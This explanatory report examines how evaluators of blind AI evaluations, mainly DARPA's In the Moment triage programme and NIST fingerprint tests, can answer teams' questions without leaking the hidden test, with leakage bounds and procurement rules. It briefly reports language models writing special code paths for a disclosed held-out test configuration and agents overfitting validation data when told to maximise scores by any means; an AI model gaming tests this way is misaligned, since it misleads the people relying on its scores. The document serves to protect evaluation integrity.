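# Answering teams' questions in blind AI evaluations: policies for evaluators

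## What is a blind evaluation programme, and what do its teams ask?

A blind AI evaluation is a test of AI systems on material that their developers have not seen. One organisation, the evaluator, designs, runs and scores the test. Several teams each enter a system (US defence research programmes call a team a "performer"). The evaluator withholds the scenarios, data and scoring keys (the hidden test) from the teams until the evaluation is over. The teams still have to build software that works during the evaluation, so they send the evaluator clarification questions about the rules, interfaces, scoring and scenarios. Some true answers would also reveal something about the hidden test, so the evaluator needs a policy on what to answer, when, and to whom.

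### Why evaluators hide the test

A high score on known items may mean that the system is good at the task or that the team prepared it for those items. For example, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published 62 scenarios about medical triage, the sorting of casualties by priority, with labelled answers in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. A short program could store all 62 answers and score 100%. Stored answers don't help with scenarios the team has never seen, so a high score on those is evidence of general ability, at least over the range of situations from which the evaluator drew the test.

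The strictest way to hide a test from teams is for the evaluator to run their software for them. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a current competition, teams submit code by a deadline (DARPA, 2026). Administrators build the program from that code and run it alongside the evaluator's own software, inside the network of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The evaluator's software sends input data to the team's program and collects its predictions, so nobody on the team needs to handle the test data. Correspondence between evaluator and team is then one of the few remaining ways that information about the test can leak.

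### In the Moment

The main case here is In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In its solicitation, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA asked for algorithms that could make battlefield triage decisions without human supervision. The programme is an awkward case because trusted medics disagree about many of those decisions, so there is no ordinary answer key. DARPA proposed to measure how closely a system's pattern of choices resembles that of people the military already trusts.

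In DARPA's terms, a scenario sets out the conditions and one or more situations of interest, and a probe is a single decision question within it, usually a forced choice between a few options. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes one such choice from a public dataset, in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief is more badly hurt, and the decision-maker must pick whom to treat. The paper's baseline system chose the thief and cited the injuries. When prompted to give great weight to moral desert, it chose the other person.

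Each choice is evidence about an attribute of the decision-maker, such as risk aversion or the weight given to blame, and neither is wrong. Answers to many probes together place the decision-maker in a space of attributes. The answers of a small pool of trusted humans (DARPA expected three to five) form a reference distribution in the same space. The alignment score measures how closely the system's position matches that distribution, notionally from 0 for no alignment to 1 for full alignment.

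In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) report that their early analyses suggested an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. They settled for fewer, smoothed the sparse answers into a probability distribution, and measured the gap between the human's distribution and the AI's with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With so few probes per profile, a team would benefit from knowing even one in advance.

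DARPA divided the work into four technical areas: characterising human decision-makers (which includes producing the alignment score), building algorithms that can match a chosen person or group, evaluation, and policy. DARPA (2023) named Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology for characterisation, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research for the algorithms, CACI International for the evaluation, and a University of Maryland group for policy. To prevent a conflict of interest, DARPA ruled that no organisation could hold the evaluation award together with a characterisation or algorithm award. CACI therefore tests the work of the other technical teams, though all of them must also cooperate.

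For the algorithm teams the hidden part was explicit from the start. DARPA told them that their systems would have to "generalize to novel scenarios", including scenarios written by the evaluator. The planned test of an algorithm went as follows:

1. The evaluator marks out a region of the attribute space that covers a large subgroup of the trusted humans.
2. It gives the team the reference distribution and the probes that produced it.
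3. The team tunes its system towards that region.
4. The evaluator checks whether the tuned system really expresses those attributes. DARPA suggested held-out probes for this step: probes that drew the same attributes from the humans but played no part in the tuning.

In this programme, "blind" also describes the delegation experiment that DARPA sketched, in which triage professionals compare decisions by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm with no knowledge of the attributes, and an experienced human, without knowing which is which. They then say to whom they would delegate. DARPA's preliminary target for Phase 1 was that they prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between those two at random. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* describes the figure as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which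 is a different and more ambitious measure.

Phase 1 was planned to last 24 months. DARPA wanted a rehearsal of the evaluation (a "dry run") by month 16, the final evaluation by month 19, and a decision at about month 21 on which teams would continue. A team whose system fails in the dry run has about three months to fix it, and will probably ask the most questions, and the most pointed ones, during that time.

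Teams could fairly have asked some questions on the day DARPA published its plans, because the details were inconsistent. The solicitation gives the Phase 2 delegation target as 85% in a table and 80% in the text. It allows the evaluator 45 days for its reports in one place and 30 in another. The schedule puts the first evaluation at month 10, but another passage gives month 12 as the deadline for completing it. DARPA's news announcement that same month (DARPA, 2022) assigned the alignment score to the second technical area, while the solicitation assigns it to the first.

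### What has come out about its evaluations

According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Phase 2 began in April 2025, added cybersecurity as a domain, and has a delegation target of 85%. The company reports that in Phase 1 its algorithms beat baseline models and earned higher trust ratings, but it gives no delegation percentage for that phase.

The evaluation team's slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues), describe a study that recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first took an assessment of four attributes, including how strongly they favour casualties from their own unit. The evaluators then selected the AI targets most and least like that participant, showed the participant decisions by aligned, baseline and misaligned systems,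 and asked for a trust rating of each. Participants preferred the aligned system to the baseline in 85% of forced choices. Alignment correlated modestly with rated trust, at 0.22 and 0.23. The slides are undated and don't state the phase, but the 85% comes from a test on several attributes at once, which Kitware lists among the Phase 2 goals. It is therefore probably a Phase 2 result and should not be compared with the 60% target.

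The evaluators also tested whether the attribute assessment predicts how people behave in a freer virtual-reality exercise. DARPA's current web page for the programme, *In the Moment*, lists such testing environments among its four goals. British scientists used the methods in trials in October 2025. According to the UK government's news story *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants reviewed a supposed medic's responses and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

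All of this concerns the blinding of the human judges, and much less is public about how the evaluator kept scenarios from the developers. The documentation for the developers' software, *align system*, includes a command that connects to a service called "ta3", DARPA's abbreviation for the evaluation area. The command has a training-session setting and scenario names such as "desert-1-train1", so presumably the evaluator ran a server that offered practice scenarios separately from the test. Neither Kitware nor the evaluation team describes the dry runs or any question that a team asked.

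### Five kinds of question

The examples in this table are therefore invented. They fit a programme like In the Moment, and the later sections use them again.

| Kind | Invented example | Why a team would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | May the system keep memory between scenarios? | To know which designs the evaluator allows |
| Interface | Why did the server reject this action? | To get working software |
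| Scoring | Is the score averaged by probe or by scenario? | To know which mistakes cost most |
| Content | Will any casualty be a child? | To know what to prepare for |
| Logistics | On what day does the evaluation server open? | To have staff and computers ready |

The scoring question matters because the choice of formula can change a system's score considerably. Hu and colleagues average within each attribute first and then across the six attributes. Their dataset has 21 scenarios on utilitarianism and only 3 on protocol focus (the tendency to stick to the rules), so one protocol scenario counts seven times as much as one utilitarian scenario. A system that fails every utilitarian scenario and gets all the others right scores 83% by their method and 66% by a plain average over the 62 scenarios. A system that fails only the protocol scenarios also scores 83% by their method, but 95% by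 the plain average. A team that does not know the formula cannot tell which of these two weaknesses to fix first.

A content question is one whose true answer depends on what is in the hidden test. A rough way to recognise one is to consider whether the answer could change if the evaluator rewrote every scenario. The answer about memory would not change, but the answer about children might. The interface question may or may not be a content question, because the server could have rejected the action due to a badly formed message or something particular to that scenario, and the team often cannot know which when it asks.

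### Saying too much and saying too little

Suppose the evaluator confirms that one casualty is a child. Every team that reads the reply can add examples about children to its prompts and check how its system handles them. The final score then partly reflects preparation for that casualty, which hiding the test was meant to prevent.

Refusing to answer a question can also distort the results. If the evaluator will not say whether a system may keep memory between scenarios, one team wipes the memory to be safe and another keeps it, and the difference between their scores partly reflects who guessed the rule correctly. A rule in DARPA's In the Moment programme could plausibly have caused this problem. It allowed algorithms responding to probes to use only domain knowledge from documents that the programme supplied. Kitware's researchers then built decision-makers on general language models such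 as Llama 2 and Mistral, which already had medical knowledge from their original training. A cautious team, unsure whether such models broke the rule, might have avoided language models altogether, and its lower score would have been a poor measure of its skill at alignment.

The harm from saying too much depends on who hears it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any leak Team A would score 62 and Team B 58, and that a certain hint is worth 6 points. If only Team B gets the hint, it finishes on 64 and overtakes Team A. This is unequal information, and it distorts the ranking. If both teams get the hint, they finish on 68 and 64. The order survives, but both scores are too high, and with a pass mark of 60 Team B passes a test that it should have failed. This is leakage to everyone. (The order survives only if both teams make equally good use of the hint. A team with more staff may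 well gain more from it.)

Which of the two matters more depends on how the scores are used. A contest that awards a prize to the best entry can tolerate some inflation if all entries share it. In the Moment had fixed targets and also made decisions about individual teams, so both kinds of harm could affect it. Its delegation measure is partly protected because it compares the aligned algorithm with a baseline. A hint about the injuries in the test would probably improve both, but a hint about which attributes the probes bring out would improve only the aligned algorithm and could raise the delegation figure directly.

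Evaluators have four main policies for handling questions, and can combine them:

- **Broadcast answers:** the evaluator sends every answer to all teams at the same time, usually without naming the team that asked.
- **Batching:** the evaluator collects questions until a set date and answers them together.
- **Refusal:** the evaluator declines to answer content questions.
- **An answer log:** the evaluator keeps a dated record of every question, answer and refusal, and of who received it.

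## How can an answer reveal what is in the hidden test?

An evaluator can reveal part of a hidden test without quoting it. The evaluator may describe the test data, mention what the test leaves out or what does not count towards the score, or answer a question that assumes something the team has guessed correctly. Two answers that are harmless separately may also point to a particular scenario when combined.

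Real answers to teams' questions are easiest to find at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested companies' fingerprint software on hidden data for many years. As in the DARPA Triage Challenge, the evaluator runs the teams' software on its own machines.

### Describing the test

In 2009 NIST was preparing to evaluate software that compares latent prints, the marks that fingers leave on objects, with a gallery of prints from known people. One participant asked how to treat several records of the same person. The organisers replied in *ELFT-EFS Evaluation #1 Questions and answers to date* (2009) that the software could combine them, and added that in the gallery for most of the tests, each person would have ten rolled prints and ten flat ones. A team could then concentrate on combining the two prints of each finger, and spend less time on the smaller galleries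 that had only one print per finger.

Another participant was more open about its motives. The practice data included "skeletons", ridge tracings drawn by human examiners, and the participant doubted that the hidden data would. If it did, the participant's strategy would focus on them. NIST answered that some of the latent prints would have skeletons, but not all. The participant now knew that working on skeletons would help, and that it also needed a method for prints without them. In a companion document, *ELFT-EFS Public Challenge Questions and answers to date* (2009), NIST had already told teams that the hidden test would include searches with the image alone and searches with a marked region of interest, so teams knew to prepare for both.

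A disclosed detail can also shape a system without anyone deciding to exploit it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), Gallego had language models rewrite programs for graphics processors to run faster. For each task he held back one configuration and used it only at the end, to check that the speed-up carried over. Three of the cryptography task descriptions disclosed the held-back configuration by mistake. In four cases the model wrote a separate fast path for that configuration, although nobody had asked the models to game anything.

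Gallego then reran those tasks with and without the disclosure, changing nothing else. Without it, all four special paths disappeared. The overall pass rate on the held-back configurations stayed flat, so disclosure did not always produce a better result. But in one case, the program ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-back configuration with the disclosure and at 0.68 times without it. A team that pastes an evaluator's replies into its coding agent's instructions could plausibly get the same effect by accident.

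### Saying what the test leaves out

In April 2021, NIST wrote to prospective participants in its later programme, the *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)*, that it would not at first evaluate every kind of search its interface allowed. It guaranteed that for at least three months it would not run searches that combine several latent prints, or searches of a database that itself contains latent prints. NIST added that a team "could submit a minimal implementation now" and replace it before those searches began.

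So a team could put all its effort into ordinary searches. The benefit depended on how long the exclusion lasted, which was much longer than three months. In October 2023 NIST was still planning to add searches of latent prints in the database. A company that had treated the three months as a deadline finished its work on those searches more than two years early.

The guarantee probably did little harm in this programme, because NIST sent it to all prospective participants, teams could submit again, and the software they used to check their submissions exercised every scenario at least once. A similar guarantee could do more harm in a one-off evaluation. If the evaluator of a triage system promises not to test burns, and a team therefore neglects burns, no later round will expose the weakness.

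An exclusion is safer when it also changes the published task. In response to complaints, NIST's *API Change for Reference Database on Disk* (2021) removed the functions that modified the database and said that the database would never change once the software had created it. Anyone who reads the new interface can see that the software does not have to modify the database. After the April message, by contrast, the excluded searches were still in the interface, and a reader of the first results could have assumed that NIST had tested them.

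### Letting a premise stand

A team can put its guess inside the question. If it asks "How many of the child casualties can walk?", any number the evaluator gives confirms that there are child casualties. The reply "We can't tell you how many of the children can walk" also confirms it, even though it looks like a refusal.

A participant in NIST's 2009 evaluation wrote that it understood most latent prints to have a known pattern type (the general class of a fingerprint, such as a loop or a whorl), and asked what proportion did not. NIST replied that the proportion would be about the same as in the practice data. It did not comment on "most", but participants had the practice data and could count how many prints lacked a known type. If most prints did have one, a team could safely use pattern type to discard much of the gallery early in a search.

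The evaluator therefore has to check the assumptions behind a question as well as the question itself. An assumption is harder to notice when it is true and the person replying has known it for months.

### Saying what does not count

In 2018 NIST ran a prize contest for software that generates artificial datasets that preserve the statistical patterns of real records while protecting the people in them. A participant asked whether the score would depend on how long the software took to run. NIST's *Q & A Session for Challenge Webinar* (2018) gives the answer as "Nope!", although finalists' code would have to run without memory errors. Teams then knew they could accept hours of extra computation for a small gain in accuracy.

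This answer would have been the same if NIST had replaced every record in the hidden data, so it reveals nothing about those records. But it told teams that speed doesn't affect their score, so a winning entry may be very slow, and its rank is no evidence that anyone could use it in a hurry. That's acceptable if the organisers don't care about speed, but for battlefield triage they presumably would.

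Sometimes the same kind of answer does depend on the test's content. In the 2009 evaluation, NIST said it would measure speed on the searches that supplied both the image and the full baseline set of examiners' markings. A team could make those searches fast and take longer over the rest, though NIST limited this by allowing searches with the image alone at most twice the time. An evaluator in a triage programme who says "the evacuation probes won't count" also tells the teams that the test contains evacuation probes.

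### Answers that combine

Teams could learn more from some of NIST's routine figures by combining them. NIST said that its largest gallery would hold 100,000 people with two sets of ten prints each, and that software could spend an average of 0.025 seconds on each set per latent print. One search of the whole gallery could therefore take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Knowing this, a team could plan how long to spend on a quick pass over the whole gallery and how long on a slow comparison of the best candidates. NIST would surely have been happy for teams to work this out.

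An evaluator would be less happy about this invented case. It has written two families of triage scenarios set on water, one about a ship fire and one about a flood. One team asks whether its system needs to understand water hazards, and the evaluator says that exactly one of the two families is in the test. Weeks later, another team asks about moving casualties between decks, and a different member of staff replies that no scenario takes place on a ship. Neither reply names a family that is in the test, but anyone who has both knows that the test includes a flood. Follow-up questions make such deductions easier, because a team can choose each question based on the last answer.

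### Item leaks and design leaks

Except for those that only explain the scoring, all these answers leak information in one of two ways. An item leak reveals something about the particular scenarios or probes in the hidden test, such as "the third casualty is a child". A design leak reveals something about the range or type of situations from which the evaluator draws the test, such as "every scenario takes place in a desert". NIST's description of its gallery and its three-month guarantee were design leaks, and neither helped anyone match a particular print.

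With an item leak, the score overstates how well the system would do on other situations from the same range. With a design leak, the score can be accurate for the range that the evaluator tested, but readers may apply it to a wider one. Suppose there are 12 families of scenarios, and a team learns that the test omits four of them and prepares only for the other eight. Its system would score 80% on each of those eight and 40% on each of the four it neglected. The test score would be 80%, which is correct for the eight tested families, but the average over all 12 would be 67%.

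Whether revealing the tested families is an item leak or a design leak depends on what the evaluator claims. If it picked four families at random and reports the result as evidence about all 12, the choice of families is part of the sample, so revealing it is an item leak. If it claims only to have measured performance on those four, revealing them is a design leak.

### Measuring a leak in bits

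Information theory gives a way to compare answers. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, and two bits cut it to a quarter.

In the example with 12 families, the evaluator uses four, and the teams know this but not which four. There are 495 ways to choose four from 12, so if all are equally likely, identifying the set takes log₂ 495, or 8.95 bits, of information. Suppose a team asks whether the test includes family X. The chance of a yes is one in three. A yes leaves 165 possible sets and leaks 1.58 bits, while a no leaves 330 and leaks 0.58 bits. The average leak, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.92 bits.

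An evaluator might think that "no" is the safe answer, since it never names anything in the test. The leak still builds up as the team asks about one family after another:

| "No" answers so far | Sets still possible | Bits leaked in total | Share of evenly spread preparation that goes to tested families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 330 | 0.58 | 36% |
| 2 | 210 | 1.24 | 40% |
| 3 | 126 | 1.97 | 44% |
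| 4 | 70 | 2.82 | 50% |

A team that spreads its work evenly over the families that could still be in the test initially spends a third of it on families that are in the test. After four noes, it spends half. Four noes in a row are fairly unlikely (about 14%). On average, four such questions leak 3.63 bits, more than four noes do, because a yes reveals more than a no.

Measuring leaks in bits also shows why it is unsafe to judge replies one at a time. Suppose the ship fire and the flood are two of the 12 families. The reply "Exactly one of the two is in the test" leaves 240 possible sets and leaks 1.04 bits. The reply "No ships" leaks 0.58 bits. Together, they leave 120 sets and leak 2.04 bits, so someone who judged each reply separately and added the two leaks would underestimate the total.

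Bits do not measure usefulness. A bit about the order in which the server presents the scenarios may be worth nothing to a team, while a bit about the casualties may be worth several points. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) uses a measure called g-leakage that accounts for this difference. The analyst specifies what a guesser gains from each possible guess, then compares the best expected gain before and after the leak. Guessing the secret in one try is a special case. If a team has time to prepare for only four families, its gain can be the number of those four that are in the test. The team expects 1.33 before asking anything, 1.58 on average after asking about one family, and 2 after hearing "no" about four families. These numbers are easier for an evaluator to use than 0.92 bits, but calculating them requires knowing something about how the teams prepare.

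### How much an item leak can inflate a score

A general limit applies to item leaks, however clever the team is. Assume that the evaluator draws n probes independently at random from a range of situations, scores each response between 0 and 1, and reports the average. The team's true ability is the average it would get over the whole range. The argument has four steps.

1. Take a single system, fixed before the draw. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its test score differs from its true ability by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
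2. Now let the team ask questions. If the evaluator's answers, taken together, could have come out in at most 2^k different ways, the team can end up with at most 2^k different strategies, one for each set of answers. Someone could have listed all the resulting systems before the draw.
3. The chance that at least one system on the list has a misleading score is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2^k × 2e^(−2nε²).
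4. Set this equal to a small probability d and solve for ε.

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(2/d)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − d, the score is within ε of the truth, whatever the team did with the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved the counting step in a general form in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, for analysts who choose each analysis after seeing earlier results from the same data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) credit them with the theorem and state it in essentially the form above in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

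With 100 probes and d = 0.05, the margin is 0.14 with no leak and 0.23 when the answers contain 10 bits, so ten yes-or-no answers widen it by roughly two thirds. With 1,000 probes, the margin after ten bits is only 0.07. Small hidden tests, which are common when experts write scenarios by hand, can therefore tolerate much less leakage than large ones.

A team can get a fair part of the way to this limit. If a test has 100 probes with two options each, and the right option is equally likely to be A or B, a system with no ability has an expected score of 50%. If the team asks whether A is right more often than B, and has the system always choose the more common option, that one bit raises the expected score to 54%. If the team can ask the same question about each block of ten probes, and the system can tell which block it is in, ten bits raise the expected score to 62%. Gallego proves that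 an attack of this general type makes scores grow at the same rate as the upper bound, provided the program can recognise which test instance it faces.

When an evaluator answers in sentences rather than yes or no, the length of the reply is a poor guide to k. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) estimates that technical English contains about one bit per character, and at that rate a 300-character reply would push the margin for 100 probes above 1, where the bound is useless. The paper's own method is more helpful, because it counts only what you would still need to tell an imagined expert who knows everything up to the moment the test was created and nothing after it. By the same logic, the evaluator can ignore anything it settled before drawing the probes and count the different replies it might have sent had it drawn other ones. The base-2 logarithm of that number is k. A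 reply that would have been word for word the same has a k of zero. A yes or no counts as one full bit, even if its average information is 0.92 bits, and if the evaluator might also have refused, the three possible replies give a k of 1.58.

### The average and the worst case

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound on the average inflation instead. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how strongly the choice of system depends on the accidents of the particular test. I can never be more than the answers reveal about the probes. For an average of n independent results, the expected difference between score and truth is at most

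$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where σ describes how widely single results vary (½ is always enough for scores between 0 and 1) and I is in natural units, of which one bit is 0.69. For 100 probes this allows at most 6 points of average inflation from one bit and 19 points from ten. The invented attacks above gained 4 and 12.

This bound depends on how likely each answer was, so an answer that everybody expected adds very little to it. Its weakness, as Dwork and colleagues remark, is that low mutual information does not make bad outcomes very improbable. If an evaluator has a 1% chance of emailing the whole answer key for those 100 two-option probes, the leak is only one bit on average, and the average inflation is small. But in one evaluation out of a hundred, the score is meaningless. The counting bound covers every key that the evaluator might have sent, and gives a margin of 0.60. An organisation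 that will run its test once should prefer the counting bound.

Both results are worst cases, and overfitting is often milder in practice. Bertran and colleagues point to earlier studies in which years of reusing the same benchmarks caused surprisingly little overfitting. In their own experiments, AI agents developed models on eight datasets and did about as well when the only feedback on each attempt was whether it had beaten the previous best. Agents seem to need little information from the test to find useful strategies. However, when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A team that asks questions to learn what is in the test is closer to the situation of these agents.

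Detailed feedback also weakens the reassurance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that a leaderboard with several criteria can leak information about its test items at every round, even when it reports only the best result so far under the weightings that teams request. An evaluator that plans to reuse dry-run probes should consider this risk before answering a scoring question with a breakdown of a team's results on them.

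### Where the bound stops

The calculation assumed a random sample, but most hidden tests are not random samples. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. In 43.3% of them, the developers wrote at least some new items by hand. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used nothing else. When a few experts write the scenarios, they are not sampling from a well-defined population, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The counting step of Dwork and colleagues still holds because it does not require independence. Whatever the chance that a fixed system gets a misleading score, k bits multiply it by at most 2^k, but with hand-written scenarios that initial chance is unknown.

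Probes within a scenario also share casualties, setting and wording. If 100 probes come from ten scenarios, and a system tends to do well or badly on a whole scenario at once, the effective n is nearer ten than 100. The margin with no leak is then about 0.43 instead of 0.14. The In the Moment alignment score compares whole profiles of choices instead of averaging over probes, so it would also need a different inequality in the first step.

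The bound still holds after a design leak. If the evaluator tells every team that all scenarios take place in a desert, and then draws 100 independent desert probes, the announcement contains no information about which probes were drawn. k is still zero, and the scores still measure performance in deserts to within 0.14. But it is less safe to generalise from those scores to other settings, because the teams may have stopped preparing for anything else, and adding more desert probes would not reveal whether they had.

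## What do procurement rules require when a bidder asks a question?

When a company bidding for a government contract asks a question, procurement rules generally require the buyer to share what it tells that company with the other bidders, because a private answer could give the company an advantage. An evaluator could copy much of this procedure. But the procedure is designed to keep bidding fair, and a blind evaluation also has to keep some information from every team.

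### The usual procedure

Details vary between countries, but a typical purchase goes like this:

1. The buyer publishes a solicitation, which describes what it wants, how to bid and how it will choose. The solicitation names one contact and a last date for questions.
2. Companies send their questions to that contact in writing.
3. The buyer sends the questions and its answers to every company that has the solicitation, leaving out the names of the companies that asked.
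4. If an answer changes or corrects the requirements, the buyer also amends the solicitation, so nobody has to guess whether the original or the answer is binding.
5. If companies need more time to use the new information, the buyer postpones the deadline for bids.

Article 15 of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Public Procurement, a United Nations template for national laws, contains most of these steps. The buyer must answer any question that arrives a reasonable time before the deadline, and must send the answer to every company it gave the bidding documents to, without identifying the asker. If it holds a meeting with bidders, it must send minutes to the same companies, again without identifying who asked each question. The World Bank's standard bidding documents have nearly the same rule. Article 53 of EU Directive 2014/24 focuses more on timing. If a company asks in good time, the buyer must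 give all bidders the additional information at least six days before tenders are due, or four days in an accelerated procedure.

### The US rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most US federal purchases, has different rules for questions in its two main kinds of competition. In sealed bidding (Part 14), the buyer opens the bids in public and chooses on price among those that meet the requirements, without discussing them with the bidders. In negotiated purchases (Part 15), the buyer can weigh quality against price and talk to companies about their proposals.

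For sealed bidding, the FAR's *14.211 Release of acquisition information* lets only authorised officials discuss a solicitation with bidders. They must not give a bidder anything that "alone or together with other information" could give it an advantage over the others. Officials therefore have to consider earlier answers as well as the current one. An evaluator who did the same could have caught the two replies about ships and floods. Officials may still explain a contract clause to a single company if this does not harm the others, and they can give more specific information by amending the solicitation.

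Section 14.208, reproduced in the law firm Crowell's comparison of old and new rules, covers those amendments. If the buyer tells one bidder something the others need in order to bid, or would be at a disadvantage without, it must promptly tell them too. It can't award the contract unless they have had time to use the information. If an official mentions a change at a meeting with bidders, the buyer must still issue a written amendment.

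The rule for negotiated purchases is looser about timing. The FAR's *15.201 Exchanges with industry before receipt of proposals* requires all exchanges after the solicitation to go through the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. If that officer gives one company specific information that is necessary for preparing a proposal, the government must make it public as soon as practicable, and no later than its next general release of information. The first company may therefore have the answer before its rivals. Information released before a sealed-bid solicitation, by contrast, must reach all prospective bidders as nearly as possible at the same time.

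Evaluators should prefer the stricter version. In the Moment planned about three months between the dry run and the final evaluation, so a team that received an answer two weeks before the others would have had it to itself for about 15% of that time.

Private conversations are much more acceptable before a solicitation exists. The FAR encourages one-to-one meetings at that stage of a negotiated purchase. According to the Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2019), the government need not tell other firms what it discussed with one, because that firm may have described a proprietary idea. If the conversation leads the government to change its requirement, it must give all potential bidders the reason. The nearest equivalent in an evaluation is the time before anyone writes the scenarios, when a private conversation with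 a team cannot reveal their contents.

### Questions that reveal who asked

A question can reveal a company's identity or plans even when the company's name is left out. If a team asks, "May the system keep memory between scenarios?" and the evaluator circulates the question, the other teams learn that someone is probably building a system with memory.

The FAR makes an exception in negotiated purchases, where an official who answers a company's request must not disclose the information to others if that would reveal the company's confidential business strategy. In the UK, buyers usually publish questions and answers in a clarification log, a numbered list that all bidders can read. A bidder can ask the buyer to keep a question confidential, and if the buyer disagrees, the bidder can typically choose between withdrawing the question and letting everyone see it. The choice protects the bidder,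 but withdrawing the question may leave an ambiguity that affects everyone.

An evaluator can avoid some of these conflicts by rewording the question before circulating it. For example, a general version such as "What may a system retain between scenarios?" gets the same answer as the original but reveals less about the asker's design.

Anonymity also depends on the number of teams. DARPA named only two organisations for In the Moment's algorithm work, so if one received an anonymous question about building algorithms and had not asked it, it could easily guess that the other had. With so few teams, rewording the question probably protects the asker more than removing the name.

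### What the 2025–2026 overhaul changed

The US rules currently exist in two versions. An executive order of April 2025 required the government to cut the FAR back to what is essential. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, posted replacement text called "model deviations" on a government website, and agencies had 30 days to adopt each one (National Law Review, *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, 2026). The US National Archives, for example, adopted the new Part 14 in January 2026 (Wilkerson, *NARA RFO Deviation Part 14*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley, virtually all agencies have now adopted the deviations (*FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026). The 13 March 2026 edition of the codified FAR still contained the old 14.211 and 15.201, but agencies that have adopted the deviations follow the new text.

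The new Part 14, published on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site, omits the warning about information that gives an advantage "alone or together with other information". It also drops the explicit instruction to share what one bidder has learned with the others if they need it. Contracting officers must still make changes by formal amendment, give all prospective bidders equal access to the amendment, and require each bid to acknowledge it. The new text refers them to Part 15 for the release of information more generally.

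Part 14 no longer instructs officials to share answers with all bidders, but sealed bidding still requires it. Every invitation for bids must include a standard provision called "Explanation to Prospective Bidders". Under its codified wording, companies must ask questions in writing, early enough for a reply to reach all bidders, and necessary information given to one bidder will go to the rest.

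Part 15 is still changing. On 18 September 2026, the FAR Council proposed formal rules to replace the deviations. Wiley reports that the proposed Part 15 removes the references to early exchanges with industry and consolidates those activities in Part 7, which covers planning purchases. Comments are due by 19 October 2026, and the Council has given no date for final rules. An evaluator that bases its policy on one of these sections should copy the wording it wants into its own rules, because the section number may soon refer to something else.

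The overhaul has also loosened the rules on equal treatment after companies submit proposals. The General Services Administration (GSA) has adopted a deviation that lets a contracting officer negotiate further with one company but not the others. The proposed rule would keep this freedom, according to the National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). An evaluator that says it "follows procurement practice" should therefore specify that it means the rules for questions before the proposal deadline.

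### Disputes about unequal treatment

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) decides complaints from companies that believe an agency broke the rules of a competition. The decisions below, excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 15.306 (e)*, concern conversations that took place after companies had submitted proposals. GAO made these decisions under the older rules, but an evaluator would recognize the disagreements.

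In 2017, Global Language Center complained about a State Department competition. Another company, Salient, had left eight travel rates out of its final proposal, and the department let it supply them after the deadline. The department said it had only clarified an administrative error and the rates did not affect the total price it evaluated. GAO disagreed, because the solicitation had required those rates and Salient could not win without them. GAO's test was whether a company had a chance to revise its proposal, whatever the agency called the conversation. Only Salient had that chance, so GAO upheld the complaint.

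An evaluator could make the same mistake by treating a substantive change as technical support. Suppose a server rejects a team's output during the final evaluation, and an engineer lets the team change how its system chooses between casualties. The team has had a second attempt, even if the engineer recorded the change as a formatting fix.

In a 2015 case, an agency held discussions with only one company, CACI. It argued that this was allowed because the contracting officer had decided in October that CACI would win. However, the agency did not document that choice until December, and officials were still changing the companies' ratings on 20 November. GAO found the discussions unequal and therefore improper. The officer may well have been telling the truth about October, but the agency could not prove it without a record from that month.

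GAO rejected a complaint from HP Enterprise Services in 2014. On the day the Department of Homeland Security announced that XTec had won a contract, XTec asked the department a series of questions, and the department answered many of them in a conference call with XTec alone. GAO found no evidence that XTec had been able to make material changes to its proposal, or that the department had used its answers to decide whether the proposal was acceptable. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can safely give one team a private explanation once the team can no longer change its system, provided there is no later round. In the Moment had several rounds, so a team could have used an explanation of one test to prepare for the next.

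### What In the Moment's bidders could ask

DARPA followed most of the usual procedure when it invited companies to join its In the Moment programme. It published the solicitation on 14 March 2022, with one email address for the programme. Companies could submit questions until 4 p.m. on 2 May, and full proposals were due by 4 p.m. on 17 May. This gave them 49 days to ask questions and 15 more to use the last answers. DARPA said it would make frequently asked questions available on its public opportunities website, where companies that hadn't asked anything could also read them.

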